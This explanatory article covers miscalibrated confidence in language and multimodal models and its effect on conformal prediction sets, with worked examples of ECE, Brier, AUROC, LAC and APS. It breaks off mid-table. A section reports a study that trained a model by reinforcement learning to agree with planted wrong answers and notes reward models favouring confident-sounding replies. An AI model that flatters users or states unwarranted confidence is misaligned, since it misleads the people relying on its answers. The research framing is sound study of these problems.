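# Miscalibrated confidence in language and multimodal models, and its effect on prediction sets

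## What are token probabilities, stated confidence, calibration and prediction sets?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A multimodal model works the same way but also takes in images or video. Both get some answers wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens might show which answers to trust, as might a confidence figure, such as "90%", that it writes when a prompt asks for one. Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Otherwise it is miscalibrated, and confidence that exceeds accuracy is called overconfidence.

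Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in a weather journal in 1950, and researchers still use it. But developers of language models mostly leave such scores out of their reports. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

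A prediction set gives the user a list of candidate answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. The list should contain the right answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90% of the time. The usual methods build these lists from the model's own confidence, so miscalibration affects them too. How much it harms them depends on the method.

### One question, three numbers

In one multiple-choice question, the task is to pick the planet with the shortest day from (A) Jupiter, (B) Saturn, (C) Neptune and (D) Earth. The answer is Jupiter, whose day is less than an hour shorter than Saturn's.

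The prompt ends with "Answer:", and at that point the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Suppose the four letters get logits of 12.81, 12.64, 10.51 and 10.00. Only the differences between them matter; adding five to each would change nothing. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

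Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. The resulting token probabilities are 0.50 for A, 0.42 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.03 for D. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also applies the softmax to the option letters alone. This excludes any probability the model gave to other tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, so the letters' probabilities always sum to one.

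A token probability measures how likely the model is to write a particular token after the preceding text, which may differ from the chance that its answer is correct. It can depend heavily on that text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Any reasoning the model writes before answering is also part of the preceding text. In a toy experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a vision-language model reasoned and answered several times within one conversation, and the probability of its answers rose to almost 1 after the first round.

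Multiple choice is the simplest case, because a single token gives the whole answer. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often use the geometric mean of those probabilities to compare answers of different lengths. The model also assigns a separate probability to each wording of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" for a question about the capital of France.

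Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes when asked how sure it is of its answer. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) append a request for a letter and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty and 25 means a pure guess among four options. Suppose the model writes "A" and "85". It produces the 85 by predicting tokens, as it does any other text, so the number need not match the 0.50 that the softmax gave. Stated confidence can be collected without access to logits. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

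The remaining signal comes from repetition. Put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and perhaps seven replies settle on Jupiter and three on Saturn. The answer frequency of Jupiter is then 0.7. For $K$ samples with answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and a most common answer $\hat a$, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

where the bold 1 counts one for each match and zero otherwise. With free text, someone has to decide first which replies mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give that job to a second language model, which boils every reply down to a short standard answer before the counting starts.

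Answer frequency measures how stable the answer is under resampling. If the model replies with a bare letter, and the software draws tokens at exactly the softmax probabilities, the frequency is only a noisy estimate of the token probability. Over thousands of draws, A would come up about half the time. The two measures differ when the model reasons before answering, because the frequency averages over many reasoning paths, while the final token probability depends on only one. Frequency also depends on sampling settings such as temperature. A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely, so agreement between samples tends to rise. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used the temperatures recommended by the models' developers, which were 1.0 for one model and 0.6 for two others. The number of samples limits the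 precision of the frequency, so ten samples can only give multiples of one tenth.

So the answer "Jupiter" has a confidence of 0.50, 0.85 or 0.70. We cannot tell from this one question which figure is best.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Jupiter is right or it isn't; there is no 85% about it. Calibration is a property of many answers together. Confidence is calibrated when, for every level $p$,

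$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the definition of calibration depends on the distribution the questions come from, so a model could be well calibrated on trivia but not on law.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts one number on the gaps. It sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

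$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If we add another 100 answers at 60% confidence, 60 of them right, to the 100 answers above, half the answers have a gap of 0.20 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.10. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore also report the average of confidence minus correctness, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

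ECE can miss errors that cancel out across groups of questions, which will matter for prediction sets. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, half about arithmetic and half about history, and gets all 50 arithmetic answers and 30 of the 50 history answers right. Because 80 of the 100 answers are right, ECE is zero, even though confidence is 20 points too low in arithmetic and 20 points too high in history. The arbitrary choice of bins, a more common complaint about ECE, mattered little in Kim and Kang's experiments. Changing how ECE was estimated moved the difference between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for changing the text before the answer.

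The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so confident mistakes contribute most to the average. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the true chance.

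For the 100 answers given at 90% confidence, of which 70 were right, the Brier score is 0.25. If the model had reported 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Here, miscalibration adds 0.04, and the uncertainty that comes with being right 70% of the time adds 0.21. Resolution lowers the score when a model's confidence levels separate answers into groups of different accuracy. It is zero here because every answer got the same confidence.

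This mixture makes the Brier score, where lower is better, easy to misread. A model that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. A model that is right 70% of the time and accurately reports 70% scores worse, at 0.21. The guessing model knows less, but it scores better because it is wrong 75% of the time, which makes the correctness of its answers easier to predict.

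Neither measure asks directly whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. That property is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{confidence of a random right answer} > \text{confidence of a random wrong answer})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

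A model can have perfect discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers at 95% confidence and 30 wrong ones at 85%. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a user could remove all the mistakes by discarding answers below 90% confidence. But its ECE is 0.29, mostly because the answers at 85% confidence are never right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give an example of the reverse, a model that reports 0.7 confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

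Badly scaled confidence is easier to repair than poorly ranked confidence, given some questions with known answers. Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all logits by a single fitted number to bring confidence in line with accuracy. If confidence is always 0.7, however, no repair can recover a ranking from it. Del and colleagues judged their signals by AUROC alone because stated confidence may still rank answers usefully when its scale is wrong, as it often is, and answer frequency may do so even though it moves in coarse steps.

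### From confidence to a prediction set

Suppose the user in the planet example would accept a short list instead of a single letter, as long as the list contains the right answer at least 80% of the time. A naive method adds options from the most probable down until their total probability reaches 0.80, which gives Jupiter and Saturn here. This method would meet the 80% target if the probabilities were accurate, but there is no guarantee that they are.

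Split conformal prediction sets the cut-off from evidence. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay out the procedure, which runs as follows for a permitted error rate $\alpha$:

1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that is high when candidate answer $y$ fits question $x$ badly according to the model.
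2. Collect $n$ labelled questions that the model did not see in training, and compute the score of the true answer to each.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new question, score every candidate and put those with $s(x, y) \le \hat q$ into the set.

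The labelled questions are called calibration questions, which can be misleading because they are used to set the threshold and do not correct the model's miscalibrated probabilities.

The simplest score, called LAC for "least ambiguous classifier", is one minus the probability of the candidate, $s(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$. Suppose the true answers to nine calibration questions have LAC scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The score of 0.90 means the model gave that true answer a probability of only 0.10. With a permitted error of 20%, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60, because $(9+1) \times 0.8 = 8$. An option enters the set if its score is at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40. The planet question has probabilities 0.50, 0.42, 0.05 and 0.03, so its set is Jupiter and Saturn.

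With a permitted error of 5%, the position would be 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but nine questions give only nine scores. The threshold then has to let in every answer, because nine questions are too few to guarantee 95% coverage with a shorter list.

The procedure guarantees marginal coverage, which means that the set contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over all questions. A counting argument about ranks proves this for any model, good or bad. The average is also over random draws of the calibration questions, so coverage with a particular calibration set may be slightly above or below the target. For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration questions, Angelopoulos and Bates give a typical range of 88% to 92%.

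The guarantee has one real condition, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and test questions together would not change their joint distribution. Drawing both at random from one pool satisfies it. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) deliberately violated this condition with LLaMA-13B, an early open model. They set a threshold for 90% coverage on high school computer science questions and applied it to business ethics questions, where coverage was about 83%.

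### LAC, APS and the hard questions

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that if the probabilities are true, LAC's rule of keeping every option whose probability is above one common cut-off gives the smallest average set for a required coverage. Each option added increases the total size by one and the total coverage by that option's probability, so adding the most probable options first, whichever question they belong to, reaches the required coverage with the fewest options.

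LAC tends to include few options on hard questions. When four options each have a probability near 0.25, adding any one of them makes the set larger but adds little coverage, so LAC tends to leave them out. In the worked case, where an option needs a probability of at least 0.40 to be included, a set can never hold more than two options, because three would have probabilities summing to more than one. If the model's best option has a probability of 0.30, the set is empty. Sadinle and colleagues knew about these empty sets and suggested either filling them with an ordinary classifier's single answer or gradually lowering the cut-offs until no set is empty.

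Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, started from the needs of each single question instead. If the true probabilities of three labels were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the smallest set with 90% coverage for that very case would hold the top two. Their APS score (for "adaptive prediction sets") copies this logic. It is the summed probability of all candidates ranked at or above the one in question:

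$$s(x,y) = \sum_{y':\, p_{y'}(x) \ge p_y(x)} p_{y'}(x)$$

On the planet question, the APS scores are 0.50 for Jupiter, 0.92 for Saturn, 0.97 for Neptune and 1.00 for Earth. The threshold again comes from the scores of true answers on calibration questions. Versions of APS differ on whether to include the option that carries the sum past the threshold. The plain rule in step 4 excludes it, which can leave the set empty when the model is very confident in one option. Angelopoulos and Bates include it, while Romano and colleagues decide at random, which makes the sets slightly smaller. The table includes it and assumes an APS threshold of 0.90.

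| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | LAC set, threshold 0.60 | APS set, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | A |
| 0.50, 0.42, 0.05, 0.03 | A, B | A, B |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | empty | A, B, C, D |

APS produces larger sets than LAC, but it misses the coverage target by less on the worst classes. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) compared the two on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 labels, using an image classifier and a 90% target. LAC sets held 1.95 labels on average and APS sets 6.34. On the 5% of classes where coverage was furthest from the target, LAC was off by 23.1 points and APS by 16.0. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models that look up documents before answering, describes the same trade-off and reports set sizes based on both scores.

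### What makes a set good

Coverage alone is a low bar. A system could return all four options on 80% of questions, return nothing on the rest, and meet an 80% target without telling anyone anything. Size is the obvious check. For $N$ test questions with sets $C(x_i)$ and right answers $y_i$, the average set size and the measured coverage are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |C(x_i)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in C(x_i)]$$

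At equal coverage, smaller sets rule out more wrong answers.

Set size should also increase with difficulty, so that users can act on a set of one and be cautious with a set of four. Kumar and colleagues saw this pattern in LLaMA-13B. Formal logic and college chemistry had the largest sets on average, marketing had smaller ones, and across all 16 subjects the model's top answer was right less often as set size increased.

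A method can meet its marginal coverage target even if its errors fall mostly on one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%. A method that always covers A and never covers B has a marginal coverage of exactly 90%. Conditional coverage is the same rate measured within one kind of question, such as one subject or one level of difficulty, and for group B it is zero. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every possible question, but no method can guarantee that without strong assumptions about the data. Sadinle and colleagues point out that, for continuous inputs, such a guarantee would force the method to return every label every time. In practice, researchers divide the test questions into groups and check coverage in the group where it is lowest.

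Grouping questions by set size is a popular way to check coverage because it needs no extra labels. Kumar and colleagues did this and found coverage near 90% at every size for most subjects. But the check can miss the questions that matter most here. When a model is confidently wrong, its prediction set contains only the wrong answer, so the question is grouped with the many easy ones that also have sets of one. If 950 questions in that group are covered and 50 are not, the group's coverage is 95%, and the 50 failures go unnoticed unless someone sorts the questions by subject or difficulty.

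## Why do token probabilities diverge from correctness?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, with no separate signal for whether an answer is true. Yet the token probabilities of a base model, which has only been pretrained, are often close to calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2022 for multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the calibration of such probabilities before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Confidence tracked accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely after it.

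Both results concerned single-token answers, and neither explained why base models are calibrated. Later work has proposed an explanation, extended the finding to free text, and begun to identify which parts of post-training harm calibration.

### The loss argument

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a simple kind of miscalibration would leave this loss higher than it needs to be. Take all the questions on which a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting every wording of it, and suppose that this answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the 70% is

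$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the 70% to 60% on all these questions, the figure would drop to 0.673. This correction is simple enough that pretraining should already have made it.

Only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when the loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the top answer's probability according to its current level. A more general version covers nearly calibrated models.

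The next step in the argument is an assumption that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn. An earlier theorem about slightly larger networks gives this assumption some support, but nobody has proved it for language models.

It remains to say when the correction is easy to learn. A model can't adjust "the probability of Paris" directly, because it only ever chooses the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that it would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

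$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $g$ is the chance that the reply will end up giving the top answer if it continues with that token, and $\tau$ sets the size of the correction. Going from 70% to 60% requires $e^{\tau} \approx 0.643$. If the reply opens with "Paris", $g$ is about 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it opens with "Rome", $g$ is about 0 and the factor is 1. An opening such as "It's" leaves $g$ at 0.7, and its factor of 0.75 disappears in the rescaling, since "It's" favours no city.

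So the correction needs a running forecast of how the model's own reply will end. Given that forecast, a small extra circuit can provably compute the rest of the correction, but the proof does not show that training would find such a circuit.

Here the model needs to predict only its own answer, not the right one, so calibration is plausible even for a weak model if the questions resemble its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer in human writing may be false. The argument also covers only the top answer, so it doesn't show that the probabilities for the second or third candidate, which prediction sets also use, are accurate.

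Image classifiers are often overconfident, even though they are trained on cross-entropy like language models. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to when training stops. Developers often keep training a classifier while its error rate improves, even if its loss on held-out images is getting worse, whereas developers of language models monitor the held-out loss and stop before it rises.

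### Testing it on free text

To test the argument, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two datasets contained maths problems (GSM8K at grade-school level and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level), and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They measured confidence in an answer by how often the model gave it across 50 samples. Both base and instruction-tuned models were tested with answers in a word or phrase, answers in a full sentence and, for maths only, answers after step-by-step reasoning.

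Only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. The results for Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences could be. The figures are calibration errors on a smoothed version of ECE:

| Qwen3-8B | Word or phrase | Full sentence | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 is possible only if the model was almost certain and almost always wrong. That figure calls for some caution, because some models, especially from the Qwen family, reasoned at length even when prompted for a single word, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those replies. The base row needs less caution, and many other base models had similarly small errors.

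Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest ones when they answered directly, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues, among others, had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. These findings can both be true because the multiple-choice result concerns the probability of an answer's letter, while the first concerns how often a model gives an answer in free text.

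Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the prediction that the argument depends on, which is that a model will be well calibrated when the distribution of its own answers is easy to learn. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained them to produce, directly from a GSM8K question, the same distribution of final answers that the original model gave over 50 samples. The original model was well calibrated where this distribution was easy to learn. Calibration was poor where it was hard to learn, which happened when the original model reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results match the prediction, but they are a correlation across only 15 combinations of model and answer style.

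### One answer, many wordings

Even when a base model is well calibrated, the token probabilities of a single reply can be a misleading measure of its confidence in an answer. Suppose the model assigns a total probability of 0.90 to replies that answer Paris: 0.50 to "Paris", 0.25 to "It's Paris" and 0.15 to longer sentences. Each number may accurately predict the wording, but the 0.50 understates the model's confidence in the city by 40 percentage points.

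The geometric mean of the token probabilities can instead overstate confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that most of the uncertainty about a name lies in its first token, which nearly determines the rest. If the first token of a five-token name has probability 0.50 and the other four have probability 1, the product is 0.50 but the geometric mean is 0.87. The geometric mean would be even higher for a longer name with the same uncertainty in its first token.

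Option letters mostly avoid both problems, which is one reason early studies used them, but they are less reliable for assistants. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) point out that instruction-tuned models tend to open with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure", and that earlier work found their first-token probabilities matched accuracy poorly.

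### Training on preferences

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The loss argument therefore still applies, at least for questions like those in the examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the probability of replies that score well under a learned model of human preferences. Without the penalty that usually keeps the model near its starting point, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring answer, even if it scores only slightly higher than the others. Likewise, under reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the best strategy gives nearly all the probability to an answer with a 60% chance of being right, even though calibration would require 60%.

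Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is $-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Huang and colleagues look at the slope:

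$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) < 0$$

If a preference pair's label never changes, the slope of the DPO loss is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss. Cross-entropy, by contrast, rises once a predicted probability exceeds the frequency in the data.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also gone through DPO. When confidence was measured by answer frequency, the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory well, although it is only one lineage.

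Huang and colleagues measured the combined effect of post-training on token probabilities. They put 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and used the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities as its confidence. ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 for the base models and from 0.262 to 0.400 for the tuned ones. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models, but right answers at that level were also more common. Their counts imply that 3% to 4% of the base models' answers at that level were wrong, which is about what good calibration would produce, compared with 11% to 26% of the tuned models' answers.

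Inflated confidence explains only part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these questions, which would widen the gap even if their confidence stayed the same. If they wrote longer answers, taking the geometric mean of token probabilities would also have raised their confidence scores.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, even though it made the models more accurate. They tested six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, took confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, and scored all four options for each question rather than only the top one. On the same plain prompt, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models. It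 rose to 0.22 for the tuned models with the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The increase from base model to tuned model with template varied widely, from 0.057 to 0.109 in the largest Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma.

By this measure, tuning the weights causes most of the harm, and the chat template adds a little. Huang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about confident errors in free text, but their counts support it less well. The base LLaMA-3-8B made 18 such errors, while the tuned model made 108 with a plain prompt and 637 with the chat template. The template accounts for most of the increase in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and about half in Mistral-7B. Tuning the weights raises confidence in every case, but how much the template adds seems to depend on whether one counts extreme errors or averages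 the gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers.

Huang and colleagues also tested the DPO mechanism by training an already tuned Mistral-7B for up to ten passes over the same preference data. The first pass barely changed the number of confident errors, from 1,615 to 1,630, but after eight passes there were 2,409. The average gap between the two highest logits grew from 3.61 to 4.38 over those passes. With a modified loss that stops rewarding wider gaps beyond a limit, there were only 1,559 confident errors after eight passes. So rewarding wider gaps without limit does contribute to confident errors when training is long. It can't be the whole explanation for miscalibration, because ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes under the modified loss, even though the logit gap hardly changed.

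The preference data may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the reward models used in RLHF tend to give higher scores to confident-sounding replies, whether or not they are correct.

These effects also apply to answer frequency. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each of the tuned models' confident errors, the same wrong answer recurred for 68.4% of the errors.

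### An attempt to isolate sycophancy

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is one suspected route from preference training to bad calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to isolate this effect by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on prompts containing a planted wrong answer. A reply earned one point for agreeing with the planted answer, lost one for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words that express certainty earned up to half a point more. A control version received supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers.

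Sahoo then gave all three versions 1,000 MMLU questions and used the probability of the top option letter as confidence. ECE was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The rise of 0.006 from the starting model to the sycophantic version is well within chance ($p = 0.38$), so the experiment did not show the collapse described in the paper's title.

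This doesn't rule out sycophancy as a cause. Training lasted only 750 steps, and before it began the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo attributes this resistance to instruction tuning, which suggests that the "base" model had already been through post-training and that the baseline included some of the damage to calibration. The uncertainty on each ECE was about ±0.03, several times the difference Sahoo was looking for. The reward was based on the model's written replies to a misleading user, while the test used option letters on ordinary exam questions. A model could become much more agreeable in its replies without changing how it answers those questions.

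### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons first, answer frequency estimates the overall probability of an answer $a$ to question $x$, averaged over every text $r$ of reasoning that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The final token probability is $P(a \mid x, r)$ for a single reasoning text $r$. If $r$ ends with "so the shortest day must be Jupiter's", the letter A is nearly certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The reasoning could have gone another way, but that uncertainty is in $P(r \mid x)$, which the final token probability does not include.

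*The Cost of Reasoning* finds that step-by-step reasoning can make token probabilities worse at separating a vision-language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The paper mostly measures this ability, called discrimination, rather than calibration. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when confidence ranks right and wrong answers no better than chance and 1 when it ranks them perfectly. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4% but lowered the ratio for answer-token probability from 0.432 to 0.219. When confidence was instead measured by how often an answer appeared in ten samples, the ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.684. A version of the model trained to reason scored 80.3%, but its answer-token probability was almost useless for finding its mistakes, with a ratio of 0.011.

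Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the higher probabilities. A masking experiment suggests that they rise because the reasoning already mentions the answer. The researchers took 3,900 general-knowledge questions about photographs from OK-VQA for which the reasoning had mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention, kept the final answer unchanged, and recomputed its probability. The ratio was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the mentions raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, random masking itself did serious harm, probably because it broke up the calculations, so the clearest evidence comes from questions with short factual answers.

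Answer frequency remains more reliable for ranking, but reasoning can make it miscalibrated too, and in base models the error is in the opposite direction. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on maths became underconfident when they reasoned. On GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but it often led the others by only a small margin. This is consistent with their theory, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it before the first token. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems.

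### An answer in the model's own turn

Some methods measure confidence in an answer after it has been written. One of them, P(True), asks the model whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of the token "true" as its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the result depends on who appears to have written the answer.

They gave the six instruction-tuned models an MMLU question four times, each time with a different one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence by P(True), which comes from token probabilities, and by two forms of stated confidence, a percentage and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

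With all three methods, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn. The table gives the average difference for the six open models and the result for GPT-5.2, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested as a commercial example.

| Method | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 | Extra ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points | 0.077 |
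| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points | 0.087 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points | 0.113 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total for the open models was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn. Sycophantic models would do the reverse and be more confident in answers the user proposes. The gap between the two turns also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, although it was usually smaller.

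Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to give. In the main experiment, however, the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, three of them wrong, so the effect comes from the answer's position in the conversation and doesn't depend on the model having chosen it. Wording may also account for part of the gap, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

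The rise in ECE also depends on scoring all four options. Three quarters of the answers in the test were wrong by design, so almost anything that raises confidence in all of them will make calibration look worse. The same extra confidence could do less harm to calibration if only the model's own answer were scored, because that answer is right far more often than one time in four. Moving the answer into the user's message is easy and needs no access to the weights, but it lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones.

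## Why does stated confidence diverge from correctness?

Most training doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, so its stated confidence can be wrong even when its token probabilities are well calibrated. The size of the error varies widely between models. Some large commercial models now state their confidence about as accurately as a person who took the same test, while some small open models state a confidence near 95% for almost every question.

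### The gap in commercial models

In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions were split equally between spatial puzzles, precise calculations, requests for a particular word in a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer with internet access took the test once, with a minute per question.

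The table shows the volunteer and nine of the models. The last column gives the Brier score each would get by stating their own average accuracy $a$ on every question, which is $a(1-a)$.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence never varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
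| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
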